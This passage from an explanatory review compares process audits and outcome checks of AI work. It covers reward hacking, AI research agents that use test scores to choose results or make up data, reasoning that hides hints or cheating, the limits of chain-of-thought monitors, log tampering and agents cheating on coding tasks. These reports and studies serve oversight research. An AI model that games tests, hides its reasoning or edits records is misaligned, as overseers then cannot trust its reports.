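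Farquhar and colleagues reply that the limit is higher than it looks, because an overseer can recognise a good step without being able to think of it. They prove a simple version of this. If the overseer correctly estimates how well an expert would do after each possible step, and the model always takes the step with the best combination of immediate reward and approval, the model will do at least as well as the expert. It can do better by finding steps the expert would have missed. The overseer can also get help from research teams or prediction markets, but must then ensure that these advisers don't reward a trick they have noticed.

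The reply shows that MONA can go beyond imitation, but not that it can match outcome training on problems like Go. Where winning is easy to define and check, people have little reason to give up surprising moves like AlphaGo's Move 37. The case for MONA is strongest where nobody can tell whether a surprising, high-scoring strategy is brilliant or a way of cheating the measurement. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where people can usually still detect and fix reward hacking.

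### When nobody knows the answer

In all these experiments, the researchers could check whether the AI was right. Lightman's team had the final answers, and the MONA team had good tests and had written the loan rules themselves. Uesato's step labellers saw a reference solution and Lightman's saw the final answer, so we don't know how many errors they would have caught without that help.

The results can therefore guide a developer who is choosing how to train a model on problems with known answers, but they are much weaker evidence about how to oversee work whose answers are unknown. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) distinguishes supervisors who can compare the steps with a known right answer from those who don't know the answer and can judge the steps only by their logic and consistency. In all of its experiments, the supervisors knew the right answer.

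Proofs are the easiest work to check without a known answer, because their validity depends only on logic and consistency. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) instructs an AI checker to split a proof into single deductions and mark each one "open" until it is fully justified. The checker may not fix a weak step by substituting its own argument.

Reports based on evidence are harder to judge. *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that research on step-level judges has focused on formal reasoning, and trains a judge for models that look up documents as they work. The judge checks whether each step is logical and whether the retrieved passages support it. The iron report could pass both tests at every step and still miss the trials that found no benefit.

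## Experiments: showing reviewers the working as well as the result

A record of an AI system's searches might reveal any trials that the iron report left out. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much such records help a reviewer. They studied AI systems that plan a research project, run the experiments and write the paper. They had a separate AI model look for faults, given either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

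### Four faults in AI-written research

Luo and colleagues tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The models behind them might have seen any existing test problem during training, so the team invented a new one. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, labelled "accept" or "reject" according to a hidden rule. The rule might be that the row has exactly three triangles and its fourth shape is red. The research system has to develop a program that learns the rule from labelled examples, then report how accurately the program labels new ones.

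The first fault they looked for was choosing easy datasets. Each system had to pick four datasets from a list of 20, and the order of the list changed from run to run. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 779 of 945 runs, although there are 4,845 ways to choose four from 20. When The AI Scientist v2 was given the best previous score on each dataset, about 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it wasn't given the scores.

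The second fault was training a program on the data meant for testing it. To detect this, the team mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test items, so a program that hadn't trained on them should score no more than about 80% or 70%. Neither system used the test data for training. But The AI Scientist v2 reported an accuracy of 100% in three of its 20 runs. It had used only part of the data or made up its own, and its papers didn't always disclose this.

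The team also tested for another possible fault, reporting whichever measure of accuracy looked better. They supplied two equally reasonable measures and found no sign that either system did this. But in all 20 runs where the instructions listed one particular measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure, leaving out the other for no good reason.

The last fault was selective reporting. Both systems try several versions of a project and choose one to take forward. They should choose without using the test scores, which are a fair measure only if they play no part in the choice. Luo and colleagues took five versions, ranked from best to worst, and reversed their test scores while leaving the other results alone. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the bottom-ranked version in 200 trials before the change, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from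 1% to 10%. Both systems were using test scores to choose, which inflates the scores they report, just as picking the best of 20 outcomes inflates the result of a medical trial.

### What the auditor found

For each fault, the team assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it. When a fault was too rare, they planted it by hand and edited the logs to match. The auditor was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had instructions on how to recognise the fault.

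| Fault | Faulty projects flagged, paper only | Faulty projects flagged, with logs and code | Sound projects flagged, paper only | Sound projects flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy datasets | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Learning from test data | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misleading measure | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 78% | 44% | 30% |

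The auditor was right 51% of the time with only the paper, about as often as a coin toss, and 74% of the time with the logs and code.

Even a better auditor would have needed the logs to detect selective reporting. A project that tested five versions and reported the best could produce the same paper and final code as one that tested a single version, but its log would contain five test results instead of one. Some other faults, such as a program learning from the test data, are visible in the code. The auditor always received the logs and code together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

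An accuracy of 74% is also of limited use when most papers are sound. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 AI-written papers and 100 have one of these faults. At the overall rates in the table, the auditor would flag 78 of the faulty papers and 270 of the sound ones, so fewer than one in four flagged papers would have a fault. An editor could use the flags to decide which papers people should examine first, but not which to reject. Without the logs and code, a flag would be almost useless, since the auditor would flag 47 faulty papers and about 400 sound ones.

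Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code with AI-generated papers. Their results support this, but come from two systems, one artificial task and a model that was small even in 2025.

### When every record has the same error

Logs don't help if they contain the same error as the report. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested this case with CrossAudit, a system that uses ordinary programs to trace each number in a report to the file and line it came from. An AI model also reads the work, and it must come from a different company than the model that did the work. Dong preregistered the studies, which appeared in November 2026.

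In the study of scientific results, Dong began with 74 correct programs. For each, Dong built a folder containing the program, its inputs, a log of the run, a results file and a short report, then made a faulty copy. In 49 of the copies, the records disagreed with one another, for example because two digits were swapped in the report. In the other 25, the log, the results file and the report all contained the same wrong number, which was off by 5% or by a factor of 1,000.

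Tracing the numbers exposed all 49 inconsistent copies and none of the 25 consistent ones, and it raised no false alarms. The AI auditor flagged 23 of the 25 consistent copies, usually because it worked out the correct result from the code. One report gave 1,000 for a quantity the auditor calculated as 1. In two of the 23 cases the auditor's calculation was wrong, so it was right to object but for the wrong reason.

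The AI auditor also flagged 12 of the 74 correct folders. Dong read these objections and found that eight were justified. In several of these, the auditor had caught a false statement about where a program's inputs were, which Dong had put in by mistake. The other four objections were false alarms.

A simpler check did nearly as well. Dong reran each program and compared its output with the report, catching all but four of the 74 faults. Those four involved numbers so close to zero that the comparison ignored the change. Rerunning a program is an output check and doesn't require anyone to trust the log. But it would not expose selective reporting, because the version a system chose to report would give the same score again.

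Dong found a similar division of labour in tables of scientific data. A program written from each table's documentation flagged 92 of 140 faulty tables, the AI auditor flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. In one table, someone had converted the average radius of three atoms to another unit, and the AI auditor detected that an average of 1.6 picometres was impossible when the radii spanned 135 picometres. But the auditor missed every table with duplicated rows, which a program finds easily.

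#### False alarms on code

The AI auditor was much less reliable on code. Dong gave it short Python functions that had passed the tests their author could see. Some failed hidden tests, and Dong counted these as defective.

| Code and instructions | Defective code flagged | Correct code flagged |
|---|---|---|
| General functions, standard instructions | 30% | 16% |
| General functions, told to look beyond the visible tests | 61% | 37% |
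| Scientific code, given the whole problem as the task | 88% | 69% |
| Scientific code, given one step as the task | 73% | 36% |

A program counts as flagged if the auditor objected to it in any of eight readings. The last two rows cover the same programs. Dong changed only the task description, and the share of correct programs flagged fell by almost half. Someone choosing an auditor therefore needs to know how often it objects to correct work, and under what instructions, as well as how many faults it catches.

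These rates don't measure exactly how often the auditor was wrong, since a program can pass all the hidden tests and still have a fault. The specifications were also a problem. Three families of models missed 57 of the 110 defective general functions in every reading. Two AI raters judged that for 44 of these, the written description left it unclear what the program should have done, and an auditor can't reliably report a departure from a requirement that nobody wrote down.

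### People who must explain their decisions

Psychologists have tested whether people work differently when they expect to justify how they reached a decision (*process accountability*) than when they expect to be judged only on the result (*outcome accountability*). Most of these experiments don't test whether a reviewer who sees the working can spot mistakes.

In 1996 Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates asked people to judge the attitudes of others and say how likely they were to be right. Those who expected to explain their process gave better-calibrated estimates, so judgements they called 70% likely were correct closer to 70% of the time. One proposed explanation is that demanding good results adds stress without showing people how to do better. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews this and other experiments that favour process accountability,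 which in some made people search for information more thoroughly or made them less likely to keep investing in a failing project.

*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies of judgements based on several clues. Process accountability helped with relatively simple tasks, but its advantage didn't extend to complex ones where people had to consider the clues as a whole. Another paper, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, reports no benefit.

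Patil and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the favourable results carry over to workplaces. In most of the experiments, people didn't know which procedures their evaluators wanted, so the safest course was to think carefully about everything. Employees usually know the approved procedure and can follow it without thinking, even when it is bad. The experimenters may also have treated the process and outcome groups differently. People in the process groups often expected an interview about their thinking, which could have made them feel that their views mattered, while many in the outcome groups were offered only a bonus.

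#### A ten-month test

A longer test took place during a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. From August 2014 to June 2015, about 1,850 people forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before 1 June. One of the competing research teams randomly assigned forecasters to three groups and gave them all the same 90-minute training. It scored one group on accuracy, one on the quality of their process, and one on both equally.

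The measure of accuracy was the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. If someone gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, the score is

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125.

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 2. When the team averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome group scored 0.28, the mixed group 0.30 and the process group 0.33. The outcome group's lead over the process group grew over the season. When the team compared individual forecasters, the difference was much smaller, at about 0.02, and only just statistically significant.

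The process group did write more persuasive explanations. Readers changed their own forecasts after reading 10.6% of them, compared with 8.2% of the outcome group's. These changes usually made the forecasts more accurate, and by about the same amount whichever group had written the explanation.

This is good evidence for judging people by results when results arrive quickly and clearly, as they did in the tournament. It provides little evidence about how to judge the decades-long forecasts that concerned Ought. The process score may also have been poor. It counted things like clicks on news stories, because forecasters who clicked more had been more accurate in earlier years. But clicking more to look diligent doesn't necessarily improve anyone's forecasts. The team didn't reveal exactly what it counted, which reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it.

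### Two kinds of record

Under process accountability, people describe their own work. Auditors of AI systems can often use a log instead, which is better because outside software records every command the system runs and every file it opens. Anyone can then check whether the system opened a certain trial, without relying on the system's honesty.

Auditing the log only works if the system can't edit it. When Luo's team planted faults and changed the logs to match, the auditor couldn't recognise the changes. An AI system with the same access could remove the evidence of a fault. To guard against later tampering, CrossAudit calculates a short code from the auditor's findings, and the code would change if anyone altered them. But such a code can't show that a record was accurate to begin with.

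Even an accurate log doesn't show why a system made a choice. Agent Laboratory's choice of four datasets would look unremarkable in any one log. Luo and colleagues had to shuffle the list of datasets and run the system hundreds of times to discover that it was following the list's order. Some faults in a process therefore show up only in experiments on the system, not in an audit of one piece of work.

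A model's chain of thought, the text it writes before answering, seems to supply the missing reasons. But the model writes that text itself.

#### What models leave out

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether models mention what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models a question with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a model used the hint, its reasoning often didn't mention it. Brevity doesn't explain the omissions, since the reasoning that left out the hint was substantially longer on average.

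*Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a summary of the research, reports that training models on right answers made them mention hints somewhat more often, but the improvement soon levelled off. The researchers also trained models on tasks where cheating could earn a high score. The models learned to cheat, but in most cases almost never mentioned it in their reasoning.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that leaving out a hint doesn't make the reasoning unfaithful. A model's internal computation may not map neatly onto a series of steps, so any written version will omit something. This is a fair point about the word "unfaithful", but it is less help to an auditor who needs to know whether the hint decided the answer.

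In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked the more practical question of what a reader might still learn from unfaithful reasoning. A hint like the professor's remark is so simple that a model can use it without writing anything down. METR therefore added clues that take some working out, such as "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and paired them with mathematics problems that the models couldn't solve on their own. As an illustration, METR imagined a model that claims a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, and then adds 7. The model is lying about the dream, but its reasoning still shows every step from the clue to 23.

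In 21,272 runs where the models needed written reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three in which a model plausibly hid both the clue and the steps. METR also had OpenAI's o3 model read the reasoning without being told whether there had been a clue. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It still caught about 99% when the clue was simple enough to use without written reasoning.

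METR had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, and this may have made the models more likely to mention the clues. It also tried prompts that told the models to disguise their reasoning, and the results held up against modest attempts at disguise.

#### Measurements from 2026

METR's result suggests that a monitor can rely on the chain of thought when the model can't do the task without it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports exceptions. In one task, a model diagnoses thyroid disease, and the monitor has to predict whether a certain attribute of the patient was one of the main factors in the diagnosis. The model may need to write out its reasoning to reach a diagnosis and still not reveal which attributes mattered most.

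OpenAI researchers released a broader set of tests in 2025. Some change the model's input and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed. Others use problems with only a few possible routes to the solution and check whether the monitor can tell which one the model took. A third kind uses questions whose answers have a known property and checks whether the reasoning shows that the model used that property.

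Results on these tests differ between models. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as Gemma, the corresponding conventional model, although it wrote less reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The evidence comes largely from tests that instructed the model to avoid detection, and OpenAI also found that the new model broke safety and security restrictions less often. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. It cautioned in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a model that shows no failures in its alignment tests may still be unreliable in some settings.

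Outside auditors may not be able to read a model's chain of thought. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic lets customers receive the raw reasoning, while OpenAI gives them only summaries. Google shows the full reasoning in one of its consoles but not to programs that call the model. An auditor who receives a summary also has to trust whatever produced it.

### Auditing with the system as a witness

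If a model writes that it cheated, an auditor has a good reason to investigate. If the reasoning looks innocent, how much the auditor can conclude depends on how often cheating would have shown in it. For example, if a system takes a forbidden shortcut in 10% of its runs and the monitor is as good as METR's, a run that raises no alarm has less than a 0.1% chance of containing the shortcut. If the monitor caught only a quarter of the shortcuts, with the same rate of false alarms, that chance would be about 8%, only slightly below the original 10%.

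METR's figure applies best to models that aren't trying hard to hide anything. An auditor who suspects deliberate deception can't assume the figure still holds, and that is when an innocent-looking transcript would be most valuable. So the auditor should rerun whatever can be rerun and use outside logs to establish what the system did. The chain of thought is mainly useful for deciding what to check.

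For the iron report, the log might show that the system opened thirteen trials and cited four. In its chain of thought, the system might explain that the other nine tested a different kind of iron. The auditor can then open those nine trials to check whether this is true.

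## Clinical trials: medical AI judged by outcomes

An auditor can open the nine trials that the iron report left out, but has nothing comparable to open when a radiologist reads a mammogram as clear. If the radiologist suspects cancer, a biopsy can confirm or rule it out within days. If a clear reading is wrong, the error usually becomes apparent only later. Medicine therefore relies heavily on statistical validation, which here means measuring how often a way of reading mammograms fails.

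### The Swedish mammography trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results of MASAI, a trial of AI in Swedish breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other, an AI system sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them look for cancer.

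The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening doesn't detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or, if a woman has had her last scheduled screening, within two years of it.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
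| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer cancers of this kind to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported reading "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of 20%, so it narrowly passed.

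The difference in sensitivity was significant. The figures in the table imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, so most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening rather than from fewer appearing later. Finding a cancer early can save a woman's life, but some cancers would never have harmed her, and we can't tell from these results how many of the extra cancers were of that kind.

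The AI group did not get these results by recalling many more women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives interim figures for the first 80,033 participants. Radiologists recalled 2.2% of the women screened with AI and 2.0% of those screened without it, and 1.5% of each group had a false alarm. In January 2026, ecancer reported that the interim results also showed a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload.

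#### What randomisation establishes

The trial assigned women to groups at random, so the groups should have been alike in age, breast density, family history and everything else, including things nobody measured. If their outcomes differ by more than chance can explain, the cause must be the way radiologists read the mammograms. Researchers can draw this conclusion without knowing how the AI system reaches its decisions.

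A clinical trial also covers how radiologists respond to the system, which tests of the AI alone leave out. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compares an AI system with human readers on 115,973 cases from five screening services. The system detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, but it would have recalled 6.5% of women instead of 5.5%. These figures don't show whether radiologists would follow the system's good advice and ignore its bad advice.

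Readers of a trial still have to trust that the researchers assigned women at random, left few of them out of the analysis, and chose the main outcome before seeing the data. MASAI's public registration and protocol help readers check this, and the analysis excluded only 19 women. The process being audited is now the trial's rather than the AI system's, and a single audit can support every later mammogram reading made in the same way.

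### Models that recognised the hospital

Most developers first test a model on stored images with known diagnoses. Research on chest X-rays has shown that a model can do well on such a test without relying on signs of disease.

The usual score is the *AUC*, the chance that a model rates a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a model trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The model scored 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

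The model had also scored much better on the two hospitals' images together than on either set alone (AUC 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia images, and NIH supplied 80% of the others. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without their X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861.

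To find out whether models exploited this, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When the two hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the model scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score rose to 0.899 at the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

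Another network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources. Metal markers that technicians place beside the patient made this easy, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Researchers call reliance on such cues *shortcut learning*.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found the same fault in models built like several published COVID-19 detectors. The training images with COVID-19 came from one collection and those without it from another, so the models could use any difference between the collections as a cue. They lost half their predictive performance on images from new hospitals.

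That drop revealed a problem but not its cause, so DeGrave and colleagues made *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's answer. The maps often highlighted the markers for left and right. The team then swapped the markers between images with and without COVID-19. The predictions shifted towards the group each image's new marker came from, and they shifted more than when the team swapped random patches of the same size.

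### Would testing at new hospitals have been enough?

A test in Indiana exposed the pneumonia model's shortcut because the shortcut didn't work there, but other shortcuts work almost everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier model with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Because hospitals everywhere use drains, the model might pass a test at a new hospital and still miss collapsed lungs in untreated emergency patients. DeGrave and colleagues likewise warned that external testing alone may not reveal shortcuts.

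Testing on patients without drains reveals this reliance on drains, and it is still an output check. But someone first has to suspect that drains matter and label the images, and the labels can be wrong. Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap in the newer model MedCLIP, 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. When they looked at five images labelled as having no drain, three had one.

A model can contain information about the hospital without relying on it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis (2026)* describes a study that removed most of this information from the features of a pathology model. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The better test of reliance is to alter the suspected cue, leave the signs of disease unchanged, and see whether the model's answer changes.

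*RoentMod (2025)* automates such changes by adding synthetic signs of disease to real X-rays. Training on the altered images reduced shortcuts but introduced a new one. Because each altered image gained only one condition, the model learned to underestimate the chance of a second.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (November 2026) took models trained on NIH images and tested them at hospitals in California and Vietnam. The models still ranked patients well, in that sick patients tended to get higher scores than healthy ones. In California, however, one model detected only one of 121 cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs), or 0.8%, compared with 42% at NIH, because nearly all its scores fell below the threshold that the researchers had set at NIH. A hospital that looked only at the AUC, which was above 0.82, would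 have missed the problem.

Saliency maps did not help identify which answers were wrong. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and added this to an error detector based on the model's confidence. The detector's AUC never rose by more than about 0.01, and for one model in Vietnam it fell. Saliency maps helped DeGrave's team find what was wrong with a model, but that doesn't make them a reliable way to tell when a model has misread an individual patient's X-ray.

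### Should doctors demand reasons?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should put careful validation ahead of explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and still aren't sure how lithium stabilises mood. London called a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice", because when a simpler model is less accurate, doctors using it miss more diagnoses.

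Marzyeh Ghassemi, Lauren Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam took a similar position in 2021. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) write in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that the three accepted explanations as a way to study a model as a whole, but not as a justification of its answer for one patient. Oakden-Rayner had earlier led the work on chest drains, so she knew the danger of shortcuts. Ghassemi also worries that explanations make people trust a model too much. In a 2020 talk summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, she cited an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors when they could see how the model weighed the evidence.

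Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that accurate answers don't guarantee healthier patients. Doctors may ignore a system they don't understand, or misread its output, so a less accurate system they can interpret may do more good. They also point out that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability may be smaller than London assumes, since simple models are sometimes as accurate as complex ones.

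This is a good objection to relying on accuracy scores, but it mostly doesn't apply to a trial like MASAI, in which radiologists used the system and the researchers recorded what happened to the women. Researchers can also test whether explanations improve decisions. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study in which showing clinicians explanations did not offset the harm from a biased model.

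The better argument for explanation is that it can reveal a danger before a trial begins. In 2015 Rich Caruana and his colleagues described a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than average, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. The prediction was accurate, and tests at other hospitals with the same practice would have confirmed it. But if a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, asthma patients who needed intensive care could have died. Someone who sees that the model treats asthma as lowering the risk can prevent this before any patient is harmed, whereas a trial would reveal the problem only after patients had died.

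London replies that the model correctly predicted what it had learned to predict, which was who dies under normal care, and that nobody should use it for a decision without validating it for that decision. That is correct, but explanations can help people notice when they are about to make this mistake. Cinà and colleagues argue more generally that developers can use explanations to discard implausible models before paying for a trial. They think explanations are most useful with health records, where a factor such as blood glucose has a clear meaning, and less useful with images, where a highlighted patch could matter for many reasons.

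Trials also can't give reasons to a patient who wants them for their own sake, or to a doctor who has to answer for a decision. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare (2025)* replies that explanations may mislead these people, who tend to mistake the factors in an explanation for causes. For example, if a model predicts death partly from a blood test, changing the test result may not change the patient's risk of dying. A doctor can tell a patient how well a system performed in a trial and who is responsible for using it, without inventing a reason for its answer.

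### When the trial no longer applies

MASAI's results carry over to another clinic if the population, the version of the AI system and the way radiologists use it stay the same. The comparison would be different in a country where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, or in a clinic that let the AI system clear women with no radiologist involved.

When the population changes, a clinic should test the system on its own patients before relying on it and reset the threshold if necessary, as the Californian oedema cases show. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced (2023)* argues that each site should repeat such tests regularly, because passing once at another hospital is weak evidence of how the system will perform at the next site or in the next year. New scanners or a new disease can change the images even if the hospital and the software stay the same.

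A new version of the model needs its own validation, much as drug makers have to revalidate a production process when they change it. The clinic can run both versions on stored mammograms with known outcomes and examine the cases where the results differ. If radiologists start to use the system differently, the clinic also has to track how often they overrule it, how many women they recall and how many cancers they find. A major change in the system's role requires another trial.

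Interval cancers are the most direct evidence of missed disease, but they are too rare and appear too late to warn a clinic promptly of a problem. A clinic that screened 1,000 women and saw no interval cancers over the next two years or so could conclude, by the 3/*n* rule, only that its rate was below about 3 per 1,000, or twice the rate in the trial's AI group. MASAI's final results appeared three years after the last woman joined, so if the manufacturer had updated its system in the meantime, the trial evidence would have applied only to the old version.

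## Observations in use: software and AI agents

Automated tests are the usual output check on AI-written code. A programmer can test new code in seconds, whereas a clinic may wait two years to learn whether a mammogram reading was right.

### Patches that pass the tests

SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of AI coding, contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, an AI system writes a *patch* (a proposed change to the code), and automated tests check whether it works. In the projects themselves, people called *maintainers* decide whether to merge a patch into the code.

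For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 patches from five AI models, the newest released in late 2025. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. Nobody told the maintainers which patches were human-written.

The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human patches, so METR treated 68% as a full score. A model would score 50%, for example, if they would have merged 34% of its patches. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Using their decisions instead of the tests lowered the models' scores by 24 percentage points on average.

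Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or didn't fix the original problem. The maintainers weren't just rejecting patches over minor style problems, because METR got similar results when it counted as mergeable every patch that they rated more than 80% of the way there.

The maintainers were still checking the output, since they read the patch and not a record of how the model wrote it. They checked it against a fuller specification than the tests, which covered the program's behaviour on some inputs. The maintainers also wanted code that other people could understand and change later.

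In METR's study, failing the tests was more informative than passing them. The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem for which the tests had rejected a valid patch.

The study leaves open whether the models could have satisfied the maintainers. Each model had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their patches after feedback. The maintainers couldn't run the tests themselves, and the newest model is now more than a year old. In an earlier study of 18 harder tasks, METR's own staff reviewed four patches that had passed the tests and found none ready to merge. But with so few patches, the true acceptance rate could be as high as about 50%.

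### Passing without doing the task

Most of METR's rejected patches could have been honest attempts that fell short, but a model can also pass a test by cheating. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), which summarizes the report, says that 16% of the successes on hard tasks involved cheating.

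More tests can expose a program that hard-codes the expected answers, but not an agent that found the project's own fix online and copied it, because the copied patch works. A maintainer might not mind the copying, though someone measuring the agent's ability would need to check the log of its actions.

In 2025 METR had an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning during an evaluation. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that this monitoring detected many cases of cheating, though it can only work when a model's chain of thought reveals what the model is doing.

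### Software with machine-checked proofs

Preparing for a few test cases doesn't help a model that has to prove its program correct. But programs with proofs still have bugs.

In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah described a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and looked for differing results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers. They also found faults in CompCert, the verified compiler, but outside its verified part. In one case, unverified code treated −1 as the unsigned number 4,294,967,295, so the compiled program evaluated −1 as greater than 1. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to cover such conversions.

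In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers work together to store data or provide a service. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong answers. Most were at the interface between verified code and unverified code, such as the code that handles files and network messages, and the others were in the specifications or the verification tools. They found none in the verified protocols, but the proofs relied on false assumptions about the other parts.

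The developers of these systems had written down what their programs should do, but CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, has no exact specification. Although it has a manual, in unusual cases "Python" means whatever CPython does. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, November 2026) describes using agents running Claude Opus 5.5 to copy CPython's functions into Lean and prove things about the copies.

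Before proving anything about a copy, the agents run it alongside real Python on at least 50,000 tricky inputs. If the results ever differ, the copy is wrong. A second agent, which didn't write the copy, then reviews the copy and its proofs. By 9 November, 4,071 functions had passed this review, and the work covered about 16% of CPython.

The project produced 418 bug reports about CPython itself. Most describe small bugs, but about 55 describe ways ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. The proofs helped find bugs because an agent can't prove what a function does without dealing with odd cases the manual leaves out, such as an object that changes a dictionary while Python is searching it. Anyone who doubts a reported crash can run the code to check it.

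#### Proofs that say too little

Andrews and Zhang first asked the agents to prove at least one thing about every function. Lean accepted the agents' proofs, but a later review rejected the work on more than half of the functions it covered. One kind of theorem was that if a function returns a number, the number is at least zero, which is also true of a function that always crashes. The proof was valid but the statement was too weak, as with the version of Goldbach's conjecture that 3 and 3 always satisfied.

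The reviewing agent now checks whether a broken version of the function could pass the same proof. In one large file, it accepted none of the 142 functions in its first review and 135 after five rounds.

Even a strong theorem about a copy of a Python function can be false of the real function if the copy is inaccurate. The copy of a function that writes JSON data did not account for the computer running out of memory, so a valid proof established something false about real Python. Andrews and Zhang therefore also test every accepted theorem's claim on the real program, which has exposed several such errors. When they find one, they withdraw the theorem and everything that relied on it. In one file, the number of accepted functions fell from 35 to 29 over several reviews before rising to 37.

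The agents choose difficult inputs, not a random sample of what users do, so these tests don't give a rate of disagreement for ordinary use. If 50,000 random inputs produced no disagreement, the 3/*n* rule would put that rate below about 0.006%. The reviewer is also an AI agent and may miss what the author missed. The project is therefore better evidence that CPython has particular bugs than that the accepted functions have none.

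### Agents that acted on the outside world

A patch changes nothing until someone merges or runs it. But an agent with internet access can send messages and change other people's systems while it is still working, and the result it delivers may not show that it did so.

#### The AI Security Institute's test

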